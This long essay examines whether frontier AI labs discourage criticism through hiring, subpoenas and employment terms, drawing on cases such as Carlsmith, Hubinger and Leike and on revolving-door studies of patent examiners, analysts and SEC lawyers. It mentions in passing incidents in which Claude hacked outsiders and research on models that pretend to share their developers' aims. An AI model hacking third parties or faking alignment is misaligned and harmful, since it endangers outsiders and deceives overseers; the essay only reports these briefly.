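Anthropic's first response came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. He promised to revise the draft bill's section on state laws to make it clearer that states could still regulate matters such as a lab's capacity to shut down a model. But he defended requiring the government to persuade a court before it could block a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had addressed details and missed the central problem.

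Calvin wasn't satisfied either, writing on 19 October 2026 that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue and listing nine reasons for doubting the company. Two days later, Dario Amodei replied at length on X. The reply had more than 800,000 views within hours, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

Amodei called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work. He said the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise frontier AI companies. He then dealt with the nine points, which Mowshowitz summarises:

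- Calvin's first four points were about growth: designing chips, buying $500 billion of computing power, letting Claude lead more of the company's AI development and spending heavily to speed up that work. Amodei said these were ordinary business, and that they predated his recent call for the industry to slow down.
- Two were about safety rules. Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and had added a weaker framework alongside its main policy. Amodei defended both changes because the company needed flexibility.
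- The last three were the draft bill, a letter to Congress that had played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these better and took responsibility.

He also listed nine decisions of his own that had cost Anthropic money and, he said, made AI safer. One was to withhold its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

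So Amodei accepted some criticism of how Anthropic had dealt with politicians and the public, but no criticism of its plan to stay at the frontier. This resembles the prediction in the 2024 argument about jobs that labs would tolerate complaints about how well they carried out their approach more easily than challenges to the approach itself. But Amodei answered the deeper challenge politely, and disagreeing with a critic is not the same as penalizing them.

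He may have been courteous partly for business reasons, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and a fight with a well-known safety advocate would have looked bad. But many companies would have avoided admitting mistakes at such a time.

The two labs' responses to Calvin are hard to compare, even though he criticised both and both disputes involved legislation. Encode had filed a brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI, whereas Calvin's dispute with Anthropic wasn't part of any litigation. Calvin was also much better known the second time, largely because of the subpoenas, so any lab that tried to intimidate him would have risked another scandal. An unknown researcher can't count on getting the kind of long, friendly reply that he got from a chief executive.

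A lab can encourage criticism by responding to it, as Anthropic did when, within days of the complaints, it promised to change the draft bill. Researchers are more likely to speak if they think it will change something.

### Why a few cases can worry many people

Both labs have restricted what former employees could say, and both say they no longer do so routinely. OpenAI has put legal pressure on outside critics. There seem to be no public cases of Anthropic or Google DeepMind doing anything comparable, or of any lab cutting off an evaluator's access because of a bad review.

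The outsiders OpenAI subpoenaed had tried to block its restructuring, and Encode had also tried to get it regulated. None were alignment researchers who had found a flaw in a safety test, so researchers have little reason to expect a subpoena for a technical critique, though they have more if they join a campaign against a lab's legal structure.

She may not draw that distinction, because she is much more likely to hear about critics who were punished than those who were ignored. Suppose 200 groups criticise a lab in a year, and it subpoenas five of them, costing each $20,000. The average cost of criticism is $500 a group. But if journalists write about only ten of the 200, including all five that were subpoenaed, someone who judges by the news would put the risk at one in two and the average cost at $10,000, which is twenty times too high.

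Something like this may be happening among nonprofits more widely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists the subpoenas among the things about OpenAI that have unsettled nonprofit and foundation leaders. Most of those leaders presumably never received a subpoena.

Correcting the mistake wouldn't remove all of the fear. A group with three staff and little money might be able to afford an average cost of $500 but not a bill for $20,000. Its director could know that the chance of such a bill was only one in 40 and still decide to criticise somebody else.

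## Critics whom labs hired, and critics they did not

Several safety researchers who have said alarming things about AI or its developers now work at Anthropic. People who doubt that criticism keeps anyone from getting a lab job can cite these cases as evidence. The strength of each case depends on which company the person criticised and whether they did so before or after the job offer.

### Joe Carlsmith's announcement

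The frankest of them is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He eventually led a team there studying how AI might transform or endanger the world. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 3 November 2025) explains why he was about to start work on the document that describes how Claude should behave.

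Few outside critics have described the danger in stronger terms. He wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might well play an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try. The best plan he knew of amounted to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, and working through it in detail had made him more pessimistic.

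He was much gentler about Anthropic's own conduct. He thought the company probably did more good than harm. He thought it was unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier lab can do, such as studying frightening behaviour in its newest models and sharing the results. He didn't want it to shut down on its own. But he wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice, and he suspected he would push harder for regulation than the company did.

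His harshest claims therefore apply to every lab trying to build superintelligence. They are closer to MIRI's call for a ban than to the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, whose leaders he credited with good intentions.

Anthropic had already hired Carlsmith when he published this post, so it can't show how the company treats applicants who criticise it. When Anthropic made the offer, it could read only his earlier work, including long reports on whether AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. Those reports contain the kind of warnings about AI that labs also give. He was also unusually well connected, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was already at Anthropic. A junior researcher without such connections can't expect the same reception.

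Carlsmith showed the post to communications staff at both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. He still published a very bleak post after Anthropic's staff had seen it, which is good evidence that the company tolerates alarm from a new employee. It is weaker evidence that he wrote exactly what he would have written if he had not planned to show it to either organization.

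### What Carlsmith agreed about speaking and money

Carlsmith worried that a lab job would distort what he told the public, and he settled the rules for publishing his writing before he joined. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can publish the rest without approval if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company, though he planned to keep its communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI.

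These are generous terms, but he still expected some friction from informal social pressure, confidential information and possible public scrutiny of a lab employee's opinions. If he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out every time he disagreed with it, so nobody can infer from his silence about a later company decision that he approves of it.

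One reader asked Carlsmith why someone in his position would accept shares in Anthropic. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, because a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if he changed his mind. He might donate some of the money, but he also cared about his own security and freedom, and perhaps about raising children. He added that refusing the shares would not have removed the pressure entirely, since an employee might still avoid annoying people to protect a salary.

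An Anthropic employee thought his shares had a tiny effect on his judgement compared with his social circle, his stable high-status job and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Another commenter pointed out that people can't observe all of their own motives, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. If he is right about himself, rules on shares deal with only a small part of the problem.

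Another reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. He said he had got stuck on its condition about public support, wanted to think that through, and might still sign. Fear probably wasn't his motive, since he had just said publicly that he supported the right kind of global ban.

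He also gave some support to the claim that lab jobs quieten critics. Many safety researchers already worked at Anthropic, and he listed the effect on people's willingness to speak out against the company among the possible harms. He said the general concern about concentrating so much talent there was real, but he still joined. He gave no example of anyone who had kept quiet.

Since then he has discussed AI in public at least once, in *Consciousness and competition*, an interview on the podcast of the research organisation Forethought. He hasn't disappeared from public debate, then, but only a sharp public criticism of a decision by Anthropic would show that he is as free as he hoped to be.

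### Evan Hubinger, Jan Leike and others

Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic in early 2023, after three years as a research fellow. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, published the week before he started, he said he didn't endorse everything the company did. He thought its work on making models more capable "absolutely has negative externalities", such as more competition between labs. But he was impressed that Anthropic had kept some of that work unpublished, and he thought its strategy was reasonable, though he was quite uncertain about it.

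That is a specific criticism of his new employer, if a mild one. But like Carlsmith's, it came after the offer.

Hubinger's later statements are more informative, because he has now been at Anthropic for more than three years. When a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest in September 2026, Hubinger replied in public that people at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill everyone. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026), he put the chance of that at more than 10% over the next decade, though he considered current models low-risk. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to solve alignment.

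Hubinger's candour must have been unwelcome at a company about to sell shares to the public. Still, Anthropic had said in 2023 that making powerful AI reliably safe was an unsolved problem, and The Rundown AI points out that his remarks fit the company's stated position. He was just blunter than his employer. An employee who publicly accused Anthropic of breaking a promise would be taking a different sort of risk.

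Hubinger also defends Anthropic. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he told a critic that the company's policy clearly specified the safety thresholds in dispute. He has called Anthropic "very good" and advised readers to keep in mind that he works there.

Criticising Anthropic is partly his job. He has led its alignment stress-testing team, which looks for places where the company may be making a mistake about safety. The team publicly asked outsiders what Anthropic should do differently. People asked the company to stop using non-disparagement agreements, give evaluators more access and say openly that the current path to advanced AI was unacceptably dangerous. The team warned in its request that it would not reply to most suggestions, to avoid revealing anything private.

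A critic who takes a job at a lab may keep criticising it just as hard internally. The lab may make better decisions as a result, but the public can no longer read her objections.

Jan Leike made the harshest accusation against a particular company. He was one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers until he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic, another frontier lab, hired him the same month (Fortune, 2024). The person who made the argument about jobs around that time had named Leike among the people to thank for criticising labs openly.

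This disproves the broadest version of the argument, that no lab will hire a researcher known for criticising any of them. It is weak evidence about criticising the lab one hopes to join, because Leike had attacked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Fortune suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic recruit. He had also led safety work at a frontier lab, experience that very few independent researchers have.

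In a 2025 interview, while at Anthropic, Karnofsky argued that humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as it could, though he still put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50. But he is married to Anthropic's president, which is another reason his case is a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's chances. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, an announcement of an earlier job, he wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest that wasn't going away, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if his wife gave up her shares.

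A researcher who moved from Redwood Research to one of Anthropic's safety teams said only that he didn't endorse everything the company did. A year later, he reported that he had overestimated how much easier his experiments would be at a lab than at a well-funded nonprofit, although access to the company's data had helped more than he expected. The smaller advantage for experiments lowers V, the extra value of the lab job in the earlier model of a researcher's decision. If other researchers overrate lab jobs in the same way, some of them are holding back criticism for a job that is worth less to them than they think.

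He also felt he now understood the views of AI companies' leaders much better. Before he started, a commenter had warned him that his idea of good safety research might drift towards whatever Anthropic did, and suggested he write that idea down first so he could tell later whether he had changed his mind deliberately. Carlsmith's long post gives readers a similar record to compare with his later views.

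| Person | Move | Before the offer | After the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | Warned about AI in general | Wrote that no lab, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for superintelligence |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI to Anthropic, 2023 | Worked on risks from AI in general | Criticised Anthropic's effect on competition, and later its lack of a plan |
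| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Accused a rival, OpenAI, of neglecting safety | Unclear |
| Holden Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment to Anthropic | Warned about AI in general | Still warned about AI in general |
| Former Redwood researcher | Redwood to Anthropic | No prominent criticism | Said he didn't endorse everything Anthropic did |

None of the five is known to have harshly criticised Anthropic in public before Anthropic offered him a job. Hiring someone like Mikhail Samin, who has accused one of the company's co-founders of lying, would be far better evidence that Anthropic doesn't hold harsh criticism against people. All five went to Anthropic, so their cases are almost no evidence of how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would treat a critic who applied.

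There are also limits to how frankly researchers speak once a lab has hired them. One lab safety researcher said he felt sad that people who heard him on a popular podcast might draw wrong conclusions because they assumed he was fully speaking his mind. He thought the risk was worth taking because the alternative was to avoid such topics in interviews altogether. Somebody replied that researchers who believe the whole situation is insane, but cannot say so on a podcast, are starting to mislead the public. An independent researcher who expects to be in that position might reasonably criticise labs before she applies, unless she fears that doing so would stop her getting hired.

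### Critics who don't want the job

Some of the harshest critics have never applied for a job at a lab. Joe Rogero of MIRI says several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier lab, and that he always tells them no. He thinks helping labs make AI more capable could be one of the most serious mistakes a person makes.

Rogero rejects the usual compromise of doing only safety research at a lab. He thinks most of that research either makes the next model more useful or gives the company an excuse to keep building bigger ones. He praises some of it, including Anthropic's work on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, but he thinks far more effort goes into making AI powerful than into making it safe. He also doubts that a new employee could steer a lab. Many safety-minded people tried at OpenAI and left, and those who remain at labs must limit their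 objections if they want to keep their positions.

He also tells people who want a lab job for the experience that anyone who meets the labs' very high bar for machine learning researchers can probably do good research elsewhere.

Rogero has no reason to fear that his published views would ruin his chance of a job at Anthropic, because he doesn't want one. He is a clear example of the selection effect. If he applied and Anthropic turned him down, it would be strange to call this retaliation, since he believes the company shouldn't be doing most of the work it would hire him for.

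He suggests METR, Apollo Research and Redwood as alternatives for people with machine learning skills. An engineer who took his advice could avoid working for a lab but still join an evaluator that depends on labs for access.

Another critic, also opposed to lab jobs, blamed friendship. This critic argued that so many members of the effective altruism movement work at Anthropic that the movement shields the company from scrutiny and finds it hard to support a pause in AI development. Such friendships would explain mild criticism from people who never intend to apply to a lab.

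Testing whether a lab is less likely to hire its critics therefore means comparing applicants who had criticised it with applicants who hadn't. Comparing critics such as Rogero with hired researchers such as Hubinger can't show this.

### Reports of being turned down

No one seems to have said publicly that a frontier lab rejected them, or warned them off applying, because they had criticised it. This is some evidence that it rarely happens, since people in AI safety write at length about their careers, and a rejected critic who no longer hoped for a lab job would have little reason to protect the lab.

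A critic who is rejected by a lab might not know why. In *Feedback request*, a former data scientist and machine learning engineer describes applying for AI safety jobs for more than three years and being turned down. Employers generally gave no reasons, and few seemed to check references. The applicant doesn't attribute the rejections to having criticised anyone, and asks readers what the problem might be.

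One established alignment researcher did learn why he lost a job, though the employer was not a frontier lab and the reason was not his criticism of labs. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, offered him a post as a staff research scientist, and he signed a few days later. Soon afterwards he told the organisation about a course he ran on politics, some of it highly controversial. By his account, its leaders withdrew the offer because they feared his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other people. One of them was more concerned about his social media posts than about the course.

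During the interviews he had also given them a document criticising the idea of automating alignment research, which was part of their plan, and they still made him the offer. This fits the distinction between technical criticism and criticism that makes someone awkward to employ. The organisation was willing to hire an applicant who thought its research plan might be dangerous, but not one who might put off other recruits. A lab could think the same way about somebody who had campaigned against it.

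It is only one case, told by one side. Many people who would refuse to work with someone because of his politics would happily work with a critic of Anthropic. Some readers thought the organisation was right to worry.

He thought many other organisations would have rejected him earlier or stopped replying. If so, he knows about the penalty only because his employer decided unusually late and explained its decision unusually openly. He was financially independent and said the decision wouldn't make him less vocal, but he worried about younger researchers who couldn't afford to lose a job.

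### Why a few hired critics can't settle it

If a lab hired even one person who had criticised it, that would disprove the claim that labs never hire their critics. To find out whether criticism lowers someone's chances of being hired, we also need to know how many critics applied and how often the same lab hired similar people who had kept quiet. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Hired | Turned down | Share hired |
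|---|---|---|---|
| Had criticised the lab | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Had not criticised the lab | 40 | 160 | 20% |

Critics who applied to this lab were only a quarter as likely to get a job as other applicants. The lab did hire two critics, so it could truthfully mention them whenever anyone accused it of punishing criticism, and reporters could interview both.

Now suppose that only ten critics had applied instead of 40, and the lab had hired the same two. Critics would then have succeeded 20% of the time, as often as everyone else. The public would see the same two hires in both cases, because most of the rejected critics would not disclose that the lab had turned them down.

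Even the full table could mislead if critics differ from other applicants in ability. Suppose the lab hires 20% of applicants who haven't criticized it, but 40% of the excellent researchers among them. If every critic who applies is excellent and the lab hires 20% of them, the raw figures would show no penalty, even though criticism had halved each critic's chances.

Raw hiring figures could also show a penalty for criticism that doesn't exist. If critics spend their time on campaigns and have published less technical research, a lab might hire fewer of them for that reason alone. A fair comparison would match people on their research record, the kind of job they wanted and whether anyone at the lab had vouched for them. It would also have to separate critics who found a flaw in a safety test from those who called for the company to close, since finding a flaw may have improved a critic's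 chances of being hired.

Small samples would also make a modest penalty hard to detect. With 40 critics and 200 other applicants, a fall in the success rate from 20% to 5% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. But if criticism cut the rate only from 20% to 15%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, more than twice the difference. Such a penalty could therefore persist for years without the lab's recruiters noticing, and a researcher with a good chance of a job might still care about losing five percentage points.

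No lab or outside researcher seems to have published separate hiring rates for applicants who had criticized labs and those who had not. The closest public records cover only people who were hired. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), for example, lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between five labs, from January 2025 to late August 2026. It also leaves out everyone who came from a nonprofit. Adding each researcher's past criticism to the list would show that labs sometimes hire their rivals' critics, which Leike's case already shows.

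The labs have most of the data a proper study would need, because their records show who applied, how far each applicant got and what interviewers wrote about them. Those records would not include people who never applied because they were sure they would be rejected.

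## What job prospects do to judgement in other professions

Labs keep their hiring records private, but in several other professions overseers' judgements and later jobs are both on record. Economists have used these records to study the revolving door, in which people move between overseeing firms and working for them. None of the studies covers AI, but they measure how people made judgements when they had the prospect of a better job.

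### Pleasing an employer or impressing one

Most of this research tests two hypotheses. Under the "rent-seeking" or "quid pro quo" hypothesis, an overseer who wants a job goes easy on the firms that might offer it. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, firms hire overseers for their skill, so an overseer who wants a job works harder to show hers, which could make her stricter.

The evidence is mixed on whether people soften their criticism of firms they hope to work for. Former US congressman Barney Frank was sure that they do, because he thought it went against human nature to criticise a firm and then hope it would hire you.

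### Overseers who favoured their future employers

In the largest study, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched just over a million US patent applications to the patent office examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that some of those examiners joined. Inventors usually pay a law firm to file an application and argue for it, so an examiner who wants to move to a law firm is judging the work of possible employers. Her name and the firm's both appear on the cover sheet of the letters she sends.

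Patent examiners granted patents 12.6–17.6% more often to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The patent office granted 63% of applications overall. Examiners couldn't have produced this result by picking easy cases from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions about her future employer with her decisions about other applicants, so the result doesn't just reflect lenient examiners being more likely to become patent lawyers.

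The patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21–27% less often. Examiners normally make an applicant add about 65 words of limiting language to its broadest claim, but they required 12 to 14 fewer words from future employers.

An examiner might simply have admired a firm, and both approved its applications and gone to work there for that reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann offer three pieces of evidence against this:

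- Examiners were also lenient to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one they joined, where they might well have applied. The difference was about 5 percentage points.
- Leniency to future employers rose and fell with the job market. It averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years.
- Examiners who later left were more lenient to firms near their old university. Colleagues who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

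The job-market result is the most persuasive, since an examiner's taste in law firms shouldn't depend on the state of the economy. The university result is weaker, because a homesick patent examiner might favour firms near her old university and also be unusually likely to leave for one of them. An overview from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more leniently. The researchers attributed this to happy memories rather than hopes of a job.

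All of this can happen without anyone making a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think it more likely that examiners avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a favour.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, show a smaller bias of the same kind. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who went to work for a company they had rated, and compared their ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employer's rating before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings.

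According to Chicago Booth, the inflation averaged 0.18 to 0.23 notches, or steps on the rating scale. That is like rating the company one step too high about one time in five. An investor probably wouldn't notice this in any single rating.

Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, studied analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. In their last year before joining a company they covered, these analysts' earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations for that company became more optimistic than those of other analysts. They were also more pessimistic than other analysts about firms that didn't hire them, so general optimism can't explain the result.

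Udland, in *There's A Disturbing Pattern Of Wall Street Analysts Recommending Companies*, also reports Lourie's finding that the analysts whom companies hired were less accurate than average, which makes it unlikely that companies chose them for their forecasting. Lourie also found, according to Udland, that analysts who spent at least a year in another job before joining a company they had covered showed no shift in their final year.

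Lourie does not rule out innocent explanations. He pointed out to Chicago Booth that a company interviewing an analyst already knows her opinion of it and has little reason to hire someone who thinks its shares are a bad buy. If companies hire analysts who have recently come to admire them, those analysts will look biased even if none of them wrote anything in order to get the job.

### Overseers who did better work

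Kempf's findings in *The Job Rating Game* (2019) fit the human capital hypothesis much better. She linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securities that investment banks had assembled from bundles of loans between 2000 and 2009, including many that failed in the financial crisis. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank.

A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, which gave Kempf a measure of each analyst's accuracy that the analyst couldn't influence. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. Optimistic analysts had no such advantage overall.

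Banks might have been picking the most talented people, so Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job also changed how analysts worked. She looked at moments when their chances of a bank job suddenly improved, such as when banks began hiring more. She estimates that ratings became 38–44% more accurate when an analyst's chance rose by one standard deviation.

But Kempf also found some favouritism. An analyst who was optimistic about a bank's deals was more likely to get a job there. ProMarket reported that, in an earlier draft, analysts' accuracy on their future employer's securities began to fall during their last year at Moody's.

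Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, also seem to have gained from being tough. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings also took place, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

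On average, SEC lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The effect was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. A move from the middle of the range of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages and an increase of about 7% in the likelihood of each of the other two outcomes. These firms have an obvious use for lawyers who have shown how tough SEC enforcement can be.

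On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined specialist firms had been softer if they had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

The study also covers only cases in which the SEC decided to sue, because the agency doesn't release data on companies it investigated and let go. It therefore can't detect the greatest favour a lawyer could do a future client, which is never to bring the case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, raised a similar objection in comments to The New York Times. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before investigations reached litigation.

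Bank regulators fit the same pattern as the SEC lawyers. Chicago Booth describes a study of more than 35,000 of them, by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, in which those who moved to the private sector had tended to be tougher regulators before they left.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study says about an overseer's treatment of her future employer and about her work in general.

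| Overseers | Treatment of the future employer | Work in general |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | 8.5–11.9 percentage points more grants | Patents drew 6–9% more citations than colleagues' |
| Credit analysts (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia) | Ratings about 0.2 notches too high | No inflation for other companies |
| Share analysts (Lourie) | More optimistic in the final year | More pessimistic about other companies, and less accurate |
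| Analysts of bundled loans (Kempf) | Optimism about a bank's deals helped win a job there | Accurate analysts were more likely to get bank jobs |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Not the main comparison | Up to 28% higher damages |

In a draft of *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2017) suggested that the studies disagree because they examine different decisions. Researchers tend to find favouritism when they look only at how an overseer treated the firm that later hired her, and good work when they look at her whole record.

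A credit analyst can be more accurate than her colleagues overall and still be less accurate about her future employer. Suppose she rates 100 deals, ten of them from the bank she will join, and her colleagues get 15% of deals wrong. She makes nine mistakes on the 90 deals from other banks and three on the ten from her future employer. Her overall error rate is 12%, so she would look better than her colleagues in a study of her whole record. If the study covered only the ten deals, her error rate would be 30%, twice theirs.

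Wollmann has suggested another explanation, that private rating agencies have to keep their customers' trust, whereas a government office can't go out of business. This doesn't fit the evidence very well, because the credit analysts who inflated ratings worked for private agencies and the SEC lawyers who were tough worked for the government.

Kempf's explanation is that the hope of a job makes people more diligent in general but more lenient towards the firm they want to join. This fits better, though it rests on a handful of studies in finance and law.

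### How far this applies to alignment researchers

An evaluator who reviews the safety claims of a lab where she would like to work is in the same position as the people who showed favouritism in these studies, though she may well be excellent at evaluating other labs.

An independent AI researcher also has few labs to move to that she hasn't judged. In Kempf's 2017 draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to move to a bank whose products they weren't rating at the time as to one whose products they were. This is largely why Kempf thought the incentive to be accurate outweighed the incentive to please. But METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies at once, so someone who worked on it and wanted a job at a leading American lab would have had trouble finding one she hadn't just helped to judge.

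The reward for accuracy may be weaker in AI safety too. Moody's corrected its bad ratings within a few years, so banks could see which analysts had been right. A lab can check a technical finding just as easily by repeating the attack. But if an evaluator judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low and none follows, nobody learns much about whether she was right. If the risk is 5%, there will usually be no catastrophe, whether she calls that risk "very low" or "alarming".

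Alignment researchers can also choose what to write about. A patent examiner has to decide every application on her desk, so her leniency shows in her decisions. A researcher has no duty to assess every lab, so she can avoid an awkward topic without leaving any record of it. The SEC study is the better comparison here, but it misses decisions not to bring a case, which are the equivalent of a researcher's decision not to write. Someone could compare every published review of a lab, find no leniency, and miss most of the effect.

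Without such a duty, the bias is also hard to measure. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia could compare an analyst's rating of a company with another agency's rating of the same company, but two independent evaluators rarely publish verdicts on the same safety claim. This comparison will become possible if labs begin to use several evaluators for the same risk report.

Unlike most patent examiners, many alignment researchers say they do their work because they fear a catastrophe. That fear should make some of them more willing to give up a job to publish something important. But it could keep others quiet if they want the job because of the good they could do at the lab.

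Patent examiners also have unusual freedom because they decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann say that busy supervisors mostly approve the decisions without close review. Evaluators usually write their reports in teams, where a colleague who doesn't want a lab job can object to a sentence that is too lenient. This is a good reason to expect less individual bias in a METR report than in a patent decision, unless most of the team hopes to join the same lab.

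All the studies mainly identify ambitious overseers by the jobs they later got, so an examiner who spent years pleasing law firms but never received an offer counts as someone who stayed. If there are many such people, comparisons with the stayers understate the effect of hoping for a job. The leniency towards neighbouring law firms is useful evidence here because it includes firms that never hired the examiner. Kempf also cites a study by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in which analysts who covered banks biased their forecasts more in favour of banks that could one day employ them. Their forecasts tended to be too optimistic at the start of the year and too pessimistic by the end, which left the bank with a forecast it could easily beat.

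These results make it likely that some evaluators are gentler on a lab they hope to join, without providing a usable estimate of how much gentler.

### Rules in other professions

One common rule is a cooling-off period, during which overseers may not take jobs with firms they oversaw. After a wave of accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred listed companies from giving key positions to their auditor's former employees for at least a year.

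Some rules restrict only part of the new job. Senior officials who leave the SEC may join a law firm immediately, but for a year they can't personally appear before the agency on behalf of the firm's clients. POGO, the same watchdog that questioned the SEC study, points out that former officials can still give valuable advice behind the scenes.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, credit-rating agencies have had to report when an analyst joins a company she helped to rate, and to review her ratings. The agency, not the analyst, has to file the report, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Moody's has most employees leaving through revolving door* (2011). Moody's filings showed staff leaving for more than 60 companies.

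A rule required share analysts who were pursuing a job with a company to disclose this in their reports on it. Lourie (2014), in *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, read hundreds of reports by analysts who went on to join a company they covered, and found no such disclosure. He knew of only one analyst the regulator had punished, who was fined $12,500.

Hardly anyone disclosed, so this is poor evidence about whether disclosure improves judgement, but it is good evidence that people won't volunteer their career plans when nobody checks. An analyst can easily convince herself that one friendly breakfast with an executive doesn't count as "pursuing" a job.

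Disclosure of completed moves has been more useful. A rating agency knows when an analyst has left and can usually find out where she went. Kempf notes that Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia used the agencies' new disclosures in their study. The disclosures came too late to prevent the inflated ratings, but they allowed outsiders to discover them.

### Proposals for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have begun to borrow these rules. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and says that payment shouldn't depend on the result. A hoped-for job could reasonably count as a potential conflict. But the share analysts' record suggests that evaluators who have to disclose "potential conflicts" will list their shares and leave out their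 job applications, unless the form explicitly requires them.

Much AI research is subject to even weaker rules. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main conferences on language technology don't require a conflict-of-interest statement, although the same authors must provide one when they publish in journals. They suggest asking authors for a short statement or adding a checkbox when they submit a paper.

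*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, asks for considerably more than AEF-1 does. It calls for public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, as patent examiners sign their decisions, and cites evidence that this has improved financial audits. Signing might work differently for an auditor who wants a lab job, since the lab would know whom to thank or blame.

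Some evidence supports a waiting period for moves in either direction. Regulators who come from industry tend to favour their former employer, but this fades with time, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* For moves the other way, the best evidence is Lourie's finding that analysts showed no bias if they worked elsewhere for a year before joining a company they had covered. But those analysts may not have been considering a job at the company while they covered it, so a forced wait might reduce bias less in someone already set on working there.

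A wait helps only if it makes the job much less attractive. The imaginary researcher in the earlier model, who valued a lab job at 100 points, would stay silent unless the wait cut the job's value below about 47. A year's wait probably wouldn't do that for someone in her twenties, although it might if she expected the most important decisions about AI to come within that year.

### What the rules would cost

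The most obvious drawback of restricting where people can work next is losing good people. Tabakovic and Wollmann found strong evidence of favouritism but declined to recommend cooling-off periods, because talented people might never join the patent office if they couldn't leave for the jobs that suited them best. deHaan and colleagues make the same point about the SEC, which would probably have to pay its lawyers more if it restricted their later jobs.

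If the chance of a bank job makes analysts more accurate, as Kempf's results suggest, closing off that chance could also make ratings worse, even if nobody resigned.

Wall Street banks have lost people to conflict-of-interest rules. In the early 2000s, regulators made investment banks separate their share analysts from their bankers and stop tying research budgets to banking revenue, as the Cato Institute explains. Analysts' pay fell, and *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* describes how banks couldn't keep their best analysts, who found investment firms much more attractive. Those rules cut analysts' current pay, whereas a cooling-off period would make evaluators' next job harder to get without changing their salaries.

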